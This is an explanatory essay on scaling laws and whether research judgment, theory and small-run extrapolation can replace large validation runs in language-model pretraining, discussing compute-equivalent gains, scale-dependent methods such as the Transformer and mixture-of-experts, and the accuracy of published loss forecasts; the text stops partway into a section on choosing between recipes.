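# Whether research judgment and theory can substitute for large-scale validation runs in AI research

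## What a large validation run is for

A validation run is a training run, at or near the scale of intended use, that AI developers use to check whether an idea that worked on small models still works on a large one. The idea may be a change to the model's internal structure, its training text, or the procedure that adjusts the model during training. Developers try most ideas on small models first because these are cheap to train, but some ideas that succeed on small models do nothing for a large model or make it worse. A large run settles whether the idea works at scale, but it is expensive, and researchers disagree about how much of that cost better theory, better curve-fitting and better researchers, human or automated, could save.

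### Compute, loss and the scaling law

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning from text, the model predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, in a run. A standard rule, also used in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.4 billion parameters active on any one token and 23.8 trillion tokens for its model Beam, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. The run used 6,144 Nvidia processors for just under four weeks. Frontier compute, the amount used in the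 largest current training runs, is greater still.

Loss is a model's average error at predicting unseen text, so lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to guessing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress on loss as the key to understanding advances in AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also points out that loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. A method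 for predicting loss therefore predicts only the results of pretraining.

Loss falls with compute in a regular way. The basic scaling law is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute in FLOP, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, A sets how far above that floor a run with little compute ends up, and α sets how quickly extra compute closes the gap. Take some made-up but realistic values: E = 1.7, A = 1,000 and α = 0.15. A run of 10^20 FLOP then reaches a loss of 2.70, one of 10^22 reaches 2.20, and one of 10^24 reaches 1.95. Every hundredfold increase in compute halves what remains above the floor. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the pattern as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes (with a floor in the formula, one has to subtract E first). The law also presumes that developers split each compute budget sensibly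 between a bigger model and more text.

A scaling-law fit uses this regularity to predict the loss of a run that researchers have not yet made. They train several small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend it to the new run. The same curve can measure how much a new method helps. Researchers train a model with the method and read off the curve how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. Dividing that amount by the compute the new method used gives the compute-equivalent gain. Reflection, for instance, built its own filter for ranking web pages by quality and compared it with a widely used open one. The gain averaged 1.35 over several model sizes, so training with the open filter would have taken 35% more compute to reach the same loss on general web text.

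Such gains look tiny when measured as loss. On the made-up curve above, a gain of 1.35 at 10^22 FLOP lowers the loss from 2.20 to 2.18. Reflection treats any change of less than 5% in compute as noise from random starting conditions and sampling. But small gains accumulate. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained combinations of the public datasets and public model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, it found a gain of 12.0 from six years of better data and 3.7 from better models, measured on benchmark questions because the datasets differed. A gain measured at one amount of compute may not hold at another, so an idea has to be tested at increasingly large amounts.

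### From a small test to the final model

In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google's Gemini models, described the work as a cycle of thinking of an idea, testing it at different scales, and understanding what went wrong. Researchers had plenty of ideas, but it was hard to decide which to pursue on "very imperfect information", because a trend across small runs may not continue and changes that help small models can hurt large ones. They guessed, partly from the trend lines and partly from a feel for what would matter.

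Douglas thought that compute and taste held the work back more than engineering labour did, and that ten times the compute would have made the Gemini programme perhaps five times faster. Douglas also explained that a team must keep training big models even while its small experiments are going well, because a series of efficiency gains may lead it to methods that don't scale, and the small runs would not reveal the problem. Douglas had worked mainly on running models efficiently, with some pretraining work, so this is the account of someone close to the work rather than a measurement. The scaling ladders that developers have published since then are much like the process Douglas described.

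Reflection's ladder has tiers of roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, below the final model of 23.4 billion. Every tier gets the same number of tokens per parameter, so a model half the size trains on half the text and uses a quarter of the compute. If the tiers kept the final run's ratio of tokens to parameters, they would use roughly the following amounts of compute.

| Run | Active parameters | Cost of one run relative to the final run |
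|---|---|---|
| Smallest tier | 0.3 billion | 1/6,000 |
| Size below which Reflection found little signal | 0.5 billion | 1/2,200 |
| Largest tier before the final model | 6 billion | 1/15 |
| Final run | 23.4 billion | 1 |

The team tests each idea from the smallest tier upwards, training the modified recipe at each tier and calculating its compute-equivalent gain against a curve already fitted to the existing recipe. It accepts the idea if the gain is consistent across tiers and the change neither destabilises training nor lowers benchmark scores. From time to time the team combines many proposals and trains the next-largest tier with them. If the result agrees with the projection, the combination becomes the new baseline. Combining proposals tests many ideas in one large run and exposes those that work alone but not together, though a disappointing result does not reveal which idea is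 responsible. Beam, trained at the end of this process, matched its predicted performance.

Even so, the ladder's runs were too small to settle every decision. Reflection had sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers and needed to decide how many to keep. The smallest runs did best with the top three tiers, and the largest runs in that comparison did best with the top six. Because the final run would be much longer than any of them, the team kept nine, relying on its judgment that the trend would continue beyond the runs it had tested.

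The Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group extrapolates further. Its "wind tunnel", described in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), consists of five runs with models of 500 million to 8 billion parameters. The team says that validating an idea takes 1% of full training compute, and it extrapolates the findings a hundredfold to a model with a trillion parameters. Together, the five runs use 35% as much compute as the single mid-sized test that the team takes as the traditional method, and they show a trend rather than one point. The team reports predicting final loss to within 0.01. On the made-up curve above, an error of 0.01 at 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to about 30% of the compute, nearly as much as Reflection's better filter gained. The error matters less when comparing two curves than when predicting one, since part of it is common to both.

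Other ladders stop at much smaller runs. The ladder in *ArchSpace* (2026), a project for testing new model architectures, has five steps from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, and its top step uses about 1/33,000 of the compute of Beam's final run.

The cost of cheap runs also adds up. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were an estimated 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. The remainder went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The estimates do not separate out validation runs, so the remainder is only a loose upper limit on what fewer or smaller validation runs could save.

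### What "substitute" could mean

The claim that judgment and theory can substitute for large runs may mean three different things, which a little arithmetic can distinguish. Suppose a developer reserves enough compute for k frontier runs to use on validation. Let x, the extrapolation factor, be how many times smaller than a frontier run an experiment can be and still be informative about the frontier. The budget then covers k·x tests. If a share p of the tested ideas works, the developer gets k·x·p confirmed improvements.

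When developers put an idea straight into the final model on the basis of theory or small experiments, the final model becomes the test, and a wrong decision can spoil the most expensive run of the year. The boldest claim is that developers need no large validation run before taking this step.

A more modest claim is that developers who chose ideas better could make fewer large runs. This takes research judgment, often called research taste, which is the ability to tell before an experiment which ideas are worth running and how they will turn out. Better judgment raises p, the success rate. With k = 1, x = 15 (the factor for Beam's largest tier) and a success rate of one in ten, the budget yields 1.5 improvements, and tripling the success rate raises that to 4.5. But because p cannot exceed 1, even perfect selection would multiply this developer's output by ten at most, unless it also found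 ideas with larger gains.

Researchers could also make the runs smaller by extrapolating their results better, which raises x. Raising x from 15 to the Ling team's 100 allows almost seven times as many tests. There is no arithmetic limit on x, but reliability may limit it in practice, because if longer extrapolations go wrong more often, some of the extra "confirmed" improvements will be false. A laboratory could be very good at extrapolating and still have poor taste in ideas, or the reverse.

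### The two positions

On one view, smarter researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and much of today's dependence on large runs comes from doing the small ones badly. Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that researchers must choose before training starts. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and got an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each size, but no usable one with 4 or 16. They then used small models to study where the normalisation layers in a transformer (the standard design of language models) should go, a question that had once taken the field years. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. The transformer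 dates from 2017, when training runs were tiny by present standards, and it still underlies today's large models, which would be odd if small-scale findings routinely failed to hold at larger scales. However, Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when losses are extrapolated, and their largest test model, at 268 million parameters, was smaller than the bottom tier of Reflection's ladder.

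The opposing view is that developers can find or confirm the largest gains only near frontier compute. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has spoken of many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An essay in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI discusses his remark and adds that small runs can also make a good idea look useless. Training a model to reason at length before it answers would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important for models of the GPT-4 and GPT-5 class. Developers working up a ladder of model sizes would have dropped the idea at the smallest size. Taste alone probably could not have prevented this, since small experiments would not have produced the evidence researchers needed to judge the idea. The essay argues that compute will probably be a strong bottleneck but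 concedes that the empirical case is shaky.

Whether research judgment and theory can replace large validation runs matters for software-only acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI progress by improving software while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. If automated researchers can skip these runs, choose them better or make them smaller, adding more researchers speeds up progress. Otherwise, they all have to wait for the same few runs, and the hardware limits the rate of progress no matter how many researchers there are.

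## Gains that change with scale and gains that cannot be predicted

A method that cuts compute by a quarter for a small model may cut it by half for a large one, or not at all. Sceptics of small experiments emphasise this, and they are right that a single small run then gives the wrong figure for the large-scale gain. But the gain may still be predictable if it changes with scale in a regular way. Whether an idea needs a large validation run depends on how its gain changes, and on whether a series of small runs would have revealed the change.

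### The gain as a function of compute

Reflection AI reported the gain from its web filter as a single number, 1.35. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead expresses the gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs C/f(C) of compute to match the old method's performance with C. If f(10^22) is 3, the new method needs only a third of 10^22 FLOP to match an old-method run of 10^22 FLOP.

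Suppose that both methods obey the scaling law from the previous section and share the same floor E. Subtract the floor, and what remains is the reducible loss: a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one. Let C′ be the compute at which the new method draws level with an old run of C. Then

b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

which gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β)·C^(α/β). The gain is C divided by C′, so

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β)·C^(1−α/β)

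If the two slopes are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The gain grows with compute if the new method has the steeper slope (β greater than α) and shrinks if it has the shallower one.

Take α = 0.08 and β = 0.10. The exponent is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. An idea that doubles efficiency at 10^20 FLOP is worth a factor of 5 at 10^22, 12.6 at 10^24 and 32 at 10^26, though nobody has improved the idea in the meantime. (C here is the old method's compute. A developer who plans a run with the new method would rather count in the new method's compute, and on that count the same two curves give growth of 3.2 times per hundredfold.)

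The formula also shows how errors affect forecasts. Suppose researchers measure the gain correctly at 10^20 FLOP but estimate β as 0.095 instead of 0.10. They will forecast that the gain grows by a factor of 9 from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, when it actually grows by a factor of 16. Crossover forecasts are even more sensitive to error. The two curves meet where f(C) = 1, at C = (b/a)^(1/(β−α)). With these slopes the exponent is 50, so an error of 1% in b/a moves the predicted crossover by a factor of 1.6, and an error of 5% moves it by a factor of 11.

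### Five kinds of idea

Some ideas don't produce two clean power laws, so it is more useful to sort ideas by what a researcher would see in a series of small runs.

| Kind of idea | Shape of f(C) | What small runs show | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gain | Level, above 1 | The same gain at every size | A few small runs |
| Growing gain | Rising | A gain that widens from size to size | A fitted slope |
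| Shrinking gain | Falling towards 1 | A gain that narrows from size to size | A fitted slope |
| Crossover | Passes through 1 | A gain or a penalty that is fading | A fitted slope and a good estimate of where the curves meet |
| No small-scale sign | 1 or less, then more beyond some threshold | Nothing, or a steady penalty | A run beyond the threshold |

Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, seems to give a gain that stays constant with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the now standard AdamW was 1.67 times as efficient as the older SGD on a small model, and that the two had nearly the same scaling slope. The mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of a model's many sub-networks work on any one token, probably gives a gain that grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two scaling studies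 of it, which found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP respectively. These estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain rises with compute.

Filtering training text may be a case of crossover. Forethought cites work in which filtering helped models trained with little compute but hurt models trained with a lot, which suggests that a developer with enough compute would do best not to filter at all. Reflection saw a milder version of this effect, as its larger runs did best with looser filtering than its smallest runs did.

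Training a model to reason, the earlier example, is the most likely case of an idea that shows no sign of working at small scale. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that succeeded. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts produces about three successes in a batch of 64. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts produces about one success in 1,600 batches, and a researcher would see no improvement. Forethought thinks it likely that the method works very badly or not at all below some scale, but calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Nobody has published a function that relates FLOP to the method's gain.

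Only ideas of this last kind strictly require a large run, and that run only has to exceed the threshold, which may be well below frontier scale. Because such an idea looks bad in small runs, a developer needs some other reason to test it in a large one.

The other four kinds require well-tuned small runs and a trend that does not bend, but trends sometimes do. In 2022 researchers corrected the standard rule for splitting compute between model size and text (the change from "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling). Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from this correction, which gives 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, 1.5 at 10^17, no gain near 6 × 10^18, and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22. Anyone who fitted a slope to the smallest runs would have forecast that the gain shrinks to nothing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, suggests that the correction came so late partly because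 it mattered little until runs were huge, and partly because finding the error took a series of very expensive runs.

### How the Transformer's lead grows

The best-measured case of a gain that grows with scale is the change from the LSTM to the Transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before 2017, reads a text one token at a time and carries a compressed memory forward. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, trained tiny models of both designs on the same public web text, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They searched for a good learning rate for each design at each size, subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses, and fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards. The final experiments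 took three days on eight Nvidia V100 processors, which a university department could spare.

The slopes were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. At 2017 compute levels, the fitted curves give a gain of about 77, a little above earlier estimates of 20 to 60. The rise from 7.9 to 29 is consistent with the slopes, since the two thresholds lie about a hundredfold apart in compute on the fitted LSTM curve, and the formula for f(C) gives growth of 3.6 times per hundredfold.

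The team also built a "Retro Transformer" without four refinements adopted after 2017, including a better way of encoding each token's position and a better placement of the normalisation layers. These refinements gave a modest advantage that was roughly the same at every scale. The Retro Transformer's slope was 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version, so the modern version's advantage grows only about 1.2 times with each hundredfold increase in scale.

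Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the progress made between 2012 and 2023 from these pieces and from published estimates for changes they could not test. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute level they assign to 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the corrected split between model size and text for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. Because these gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms, and by that measure the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total.

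A good part of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries may be one discovery whose benefit grows as training runs get bigger. Suppose a developer adopts the Transformer with mixture-of-experts, then makes no further algorithmic changes and trains larger models each year. Measured against the LSTM, the developer's efficiency rises by about 63% a year. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, it doesn't rise at all, if mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain, as Gundlach and colleagues assume.

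The total of 3,360 is less certain than the share due to the two scale-dependent changes. By the six-times rule, the largest Transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 figure is about 65,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two slopes by a quarter, keeping the curves fixed to the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The share varied much less, and the two changes accounted for the majority throughout. The total has also changed more than the share between versions of the paper. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930, twice the present one, with a share of close to 90%, and other figures from earlier versions still circulate.

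A better-tuned LSTM might also have had a steeper slope, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the objection that the strength of the scale-dependence may itself depend on scale, in which case a slope from tiny models would be weak evidence about large ones. The essay also favours better data as the explanation for some recent progress, because models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

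They argue that scale-dependent ideas may look modest in small experiments, so developers may have to commit a great deal of compute before they can recognise a transformative one. They also argue that some algorithms may do harm at small scale but help at large scale. Nobody can rule out this second possibility, but their main example is a poor one for the first claim. A gain of 7.9 on models that a single processor can train in hours is not modest. If one extends the fitted curves downwards, the LSTM matches the newer design only at about 10^13 FLOP, a run far too small for anyone to bother with. The difference in slope, which reveals that the gain will grow, showed up in three days on eight processors. The team did have the benefit of hindsight, because it knew which of the many proposed designs to compare with the LSTM.

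### Did the largest advances need large runs?

A group at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory has made the historical case for large runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorted well-known advances into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. Josephson (2025), a member of the group, then explained what this would mean for AI that improves itself, writing in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances "couldn't just be scaled up from smaller versions". The argument has four premises.

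1. Some advances help at every scale, while others bring large benefits only at high compute and do little, or even harm, at low compute.
2. The largest advances so far are of the compute-dependent sort.
3. Researchers therefore needed a lot of compute to find them.
4. Researchers also needed a lot of compute to validate them.

If all four premises hold and the future resembles the past, researchers whose compute does not grow will miss most of the gains, however clever they are. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the third premise is false, that the experiments did not support the first, and that the argument conflates gains that change with scale and gains that nobody can predict.

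To test the first premise, Sanderson and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models, with about 50 and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They tried two advances they had classed as compute-dependent. Multi-query attention saves memory by letting parts of the attention mechanism share stored values, and sparse attention connects each token to only some of the earlier ones. Both hurt the smaller model, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, and were nearly neutral in the larger one, at 0.93 and 0.96. Three compute-independent advances, used together, gave a gain of 3.48 in the smaller model and 1.80 in the larger.

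These results fit the group's categories imperfectly, although the group takes them as confirmation. A compute-independent advance should give a similar gain at both sizes, but this combination lost almost half of its gain when the model roughly doubled in size, so it looks more like a gain that shrinks with scale. The figure for sparse attention in the larger model is also odd. The lowest loss with sparse attention was 3.418, against 3.542 for the unmodified model, and under the paper's definition a method that beats the unmodified model's final loss within the run should score at least 1. If the losses are right, sparse attention hurt the smaller model but already helped the larger one, even though both were very small.

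Greenblatt's complaint was about an earlier version, which used a single model size and tested only multi-query attention among the supposedly compute-dependent advances. Multi-query attention was an unlucky choice because it is meant to make a trained model cheaper to run, and nobody expected it to lower the loss. Its value in large models can also be worked out with simple arithmetic on memory. The revised paper adds sparse attention and a second model size, which answers part of the complaint. But the new results also support Greenblatt's position, because they show a penalty that nearly vanishes when the model doubles in size, and anyone could detect that trend with two small models.

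The second premise rests on estimates from published papers. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from the Transformer at 20 to 50, from mixture-of-experts at 7 to 11 and from sparse attention at 4.8 to 7, compared with about 1.7 each for rotary position embeddings (the better position encoding mentioned above) and layer normalisation. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to the compute-dependent group. Some of these estimates are uncertain. The figure of 11 for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the processor hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, and Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in many other ways.

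The estimate that the Transformer brought a 20- to 50-fold gain comes from the original translation experiments. A Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as a rival that had used 7.7 × 10^19, and a bigger one trained with 2.3 × 10^19 roughly matched an ensemble that had used 1.2 × 10^21. The full gain was therefore already present at about 10^19 FLOP. Josephson defines compute-independent advances as those whose benefits appear at small scale and then continue or accelerate. On the evidence of Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer fits that definition. It is compute-dependent only if the term means that the gain grows with scale, and a growing gain is no reason to think that researchers needed large runs to notice it.

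The second premise is well supported if we read "compute-dependent" in that weaker sense. Gundlach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method, and the scaling studies of mixture-of-experts models also support it. The argument's first problem is the inference from the second premise to the third.

Greenblatt points out that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all came out of experiments of about 10^19 FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of a current frontier run. The first promising results probably came from runs 5 to 100 times smaller. Judging by rival translation models, the Transformer's developers did not use an unusually large amount of compute even for 2017. Sanderson and colleagues have since revised their paper to concede that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments. Greenblatt cautions, against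 his own argument, that three famous, very large advances are not a fair sample. Large effects are easy to spot, so researchers tend to find them early and on small models, and more ordinary ideas could behave differently.

The evidence on validation is thinner. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, adds up the compute used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The last column compares some of these totals with the compute used in the final run of Reflection's Beam.

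| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Share of Beam's final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 1/80,000 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1/34,000 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1/1,700 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1/28 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1/21 |
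| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1/9 |

About half of the 36 innovations would have fit under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute. Nine used next to no compute, mostly because they perform the same calculation faster, so there is no change in loss to check. These can still require a lot of hardware for a short time, and one used the equivalent of about 480 Nvidia H100 processors. Among the other innovations, compute use has grown by a factor of 2.53 a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP to develop, which is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train a frontier model in 2025.

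Both sides can cite this list. Grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention descend from multi-query attention, and DeepSeek's design descends from the original mixture-of-experts. In each case the original idea took little compute, and the version developers now use took far more. Greenblatt grants that today's versions probably came from larger experiments, but doubts that anyone knows how much the later work added, or whether careful scaling analysis of small runs would have produced the same designs. Barnett similarly distinguishes the compute researchers used from the compute they needed. People with plenty of processors have little reason to limit their use, which may partly explain the growth of 2.53 times a year.

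The totals are too low in other respects, because they leave out failed attempts and later papers in which other teams checked that an innovation still worked on bigger models. Those checks are the large-scale validation that judgment and theory would have to replace. The list also includes only ideas that reached Llama 3, so it cannot show how many others failed in small runs but would have worked in large ones. It does show that some of the largest advances had clear benefits in experiments that used little compute.

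The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Josephson considers an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who noted that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though very few groups can make runs near the frontier. Josephson answers that mid-scale experiments, on dozens or hundreds of H100 processors, probably give enough signal to pick out compute-dependent ideas when taste and theory guide the choice. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40% of their rated speed perform about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, or 1/140 of Beam's final run. That is a lot of compute for a university, and it gives large companies a real advantage, but it is far less than developers would need if they could confirm the best ideas only near the frontier.

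Greenblatt accepts that gains which vary with scale make small experiments less informative, other things being equal. He also finds it quite plausible that the algorithmic secrets of today's AI companies carry over from small models to large ones much less predictably than the published advances did. In that case, he thinks the disagreement becomes a quantitative one about how predictable such ideas are, whether researchers can tell in advance which ones will be predictable, and whether enough areas of research remain where small runs can be trusted.

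## What can be predicted by fitting curves to small runs

Fitting curves to small runs has become a good way to forecast the loss that a fixed recipe will reach with more compute, at least up to a few hundred times the compute of the fitted runs. It is less reliable for forecasting which of two recipes will be better at the larger scale, because that depends on a small difference between two curves, and poor tuning can create or hide that difference.

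### From small runs to a forecast

The scaling law used so far relates loss to compute alone. To plan a run, researchers also have to divide the compute between a bigger model and more text, so they usually fit a curve with a term for each:

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−p) + B·D^(−q)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. If a developer divides each compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens, the formula reduces to the simpler law, with a slope in compute of pq/(p + q). If p and q are both 0.3, for example, the slope is 0.15, as in the made-up curve from the first section.

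*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that the fit is unstable when every run gets the same number of tokens per parameter, which is a common design. N and D then grow in proportion, and because p and q tend to be nearly equal, the two terms shrink almost in proportion too. Many combinations of A and B therefore fit the runs about equally well. This should matter little if the large run keeps the same ratio, but the fit predicts runs with a different ratio poorly.

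Marin's *About Delphi* describes a suite of models that avoids the problem. Marin, an open project for training language models, chose seven compute budgets and trained models of several sizes at each, so the larger models within a budget were trained on less text. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports that the budgets ranged from 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP and took 81 runs. To test the fit, Marin held out seven larger runs of up to 10^23 FLOP.

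Lourie and colleagues advise using a few well-separated model sizes rather than many similar ones, and doing many runs at the small sizes, where each run takes very little compute. The compute for one run with a billion parameters is enough for 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. They also calculate that errors at the ends of the size range distort a forecast more than errors in the middle, so the tuning effort should go to the ends. They have not yet tested the full scheme.

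Each run then needs tuning, because the curve describes the best loss obtainable at each size and a badly tuned run has a higher loss. Small models are the easiest to tune badly. When Lourie and colleagues tried settings at random, 7.9% of them came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. If the losses of the smallest models are too high, the fitted curve is too steep and predicts too low a loss for the large model. Lourie and colleagues also cut the squared error of their extrapolations by 98% by lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run, as developers normally do in real training.

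A computer can then find the values of E, A, B, p and q that bring the curve closest to the measured losses. The floor, E, is the hardest to estimate, because the losses of small runs are far above it. Suppose the made-up curve is correct and a team measures it perfectly at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, but assumes a floor of 1.8 instead of 1.7. A curve with that floor that passes through the two outer points misses the middle one by less than 0.01, so the team would hardly notice its mistake. At 10^24 FLOP this curve predicts a loss of 2.00 instead of 1.95, and the true curve reaches 2.00 with 3.5 times less compute. When Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to several independent samples of 128 real runs, the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors.

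The choice of formula is another possible source of error. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula above, which adds the effects of model size and text, with others on two grids of 404 and 134 runs. It fits them all by the same procedure so that any difference in accuracy comes from the formula itself.

Extending the curve only requires putting the new N and D into the formula, but estimating how wrong the forecast might be is harder. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that the forecast error caused by a wrong slope grows with the logarithm of the distance, so it is twice as large 10,000 times beyond the small runs as it is 100 times beyond them. Uncertainty about the floor adds to this error. The usual confidence intervals assume that the formula is right and that deviations from it are random. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, found that such intervals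 are too narrow outside the fitted range.

It is safer to hold back the largest runs, forecast them, and measure the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this, along with checking the errors for a pattern. If the largest of the small runs all lie above the curve, for instance, the trend is probably bending, and extrapolating further would increase the error.

### How close the best forecasts have come

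The best-known forecast of this kind is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss, described in its 2023 technical report on the model. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training text. The final loss was very close to the prediction, though OpenAI showed this in a plot and gave no figure for the error. OpenAI separately forecast success on programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

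Outsiders can check Delphi's forecast, unlike the details of OpenAI's, because Marin registered it in advance and published the runs. Marin used models trained with 300 times less compute to predict, to within 0.2%, the final loss of a run that used 10^23 FLOP to train a 25-billion-parameter model on about 600 billion tokens. On the made-up curve, an error of that size is equivalent to about 8% of the compute, not much more than the 5% that Reflection treats as noise.

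The runs are public, so others can try to predict their results too. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods of predicting the seven large Delphi runs from the same 81 small ones. The last column below converts the errors into compute, using the made-up curve at 10^23 FLOP.

| Method | Average error in loss | Equivalent error in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula in N and D | 0.149 | about tenfold |
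| The Delphi team's own forecast | 0.0182 | about 40% |
| Standard formula plus a learned correction | 0.0093 | about 20% |

With the same data, one prediction method can produce a useless forecast and another a good one. The learned correction uses a general-purpose model for tabular data to predict the standard formula's error from each run's configuration. The corrected forecasts were off by 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP, 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23, so most of the increase in error came in the last tenfold step. The correction method was chosen after the results were public, which gave it an advantage over the Delphi team.

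Marin has since trained a mixture-of-experts model, also at 10^23 FLOP, with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active per token. Marin preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252, and Liang (2026) announced in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the actual loss was lower. A lower loss is good for the model, but the gap still counts as a forecasting error.

Fits to very small models do much worse. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a curve to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models of 60 to 600 million, some of which were trained on the same text dozens of times. The typical error was about 8% of the loss. The paper describes this as a clean transfer, and it may be accurate enough for deciding how much text to collect. But on the made-up curve at 10^20 FLOP, an 8% error is equivalent to a nearly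 fourfold difference in compute, which is much larger than the effect of almost any single improvement to a recipe.

Most of the successful public forecasts also cover runs well below frontier scale. Delphi's largest run used about 1/33 of the compute of Reflection's Beam. GPT-4 is still the main public evidence that researchers can predict a frontier run from runs thousands of times smaller, and that forecast covered a single recipe that OpenAI had already chosen.

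### Why it is harder to pick the winner

Developers usually want to know whether to change the recipe. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for example, lists a scaling-focused framework for pretraining decisions as part of its development process. Such decisions depend on f(C), the gain as a function of compute, and f(C) depends on the ratio of two slopes.

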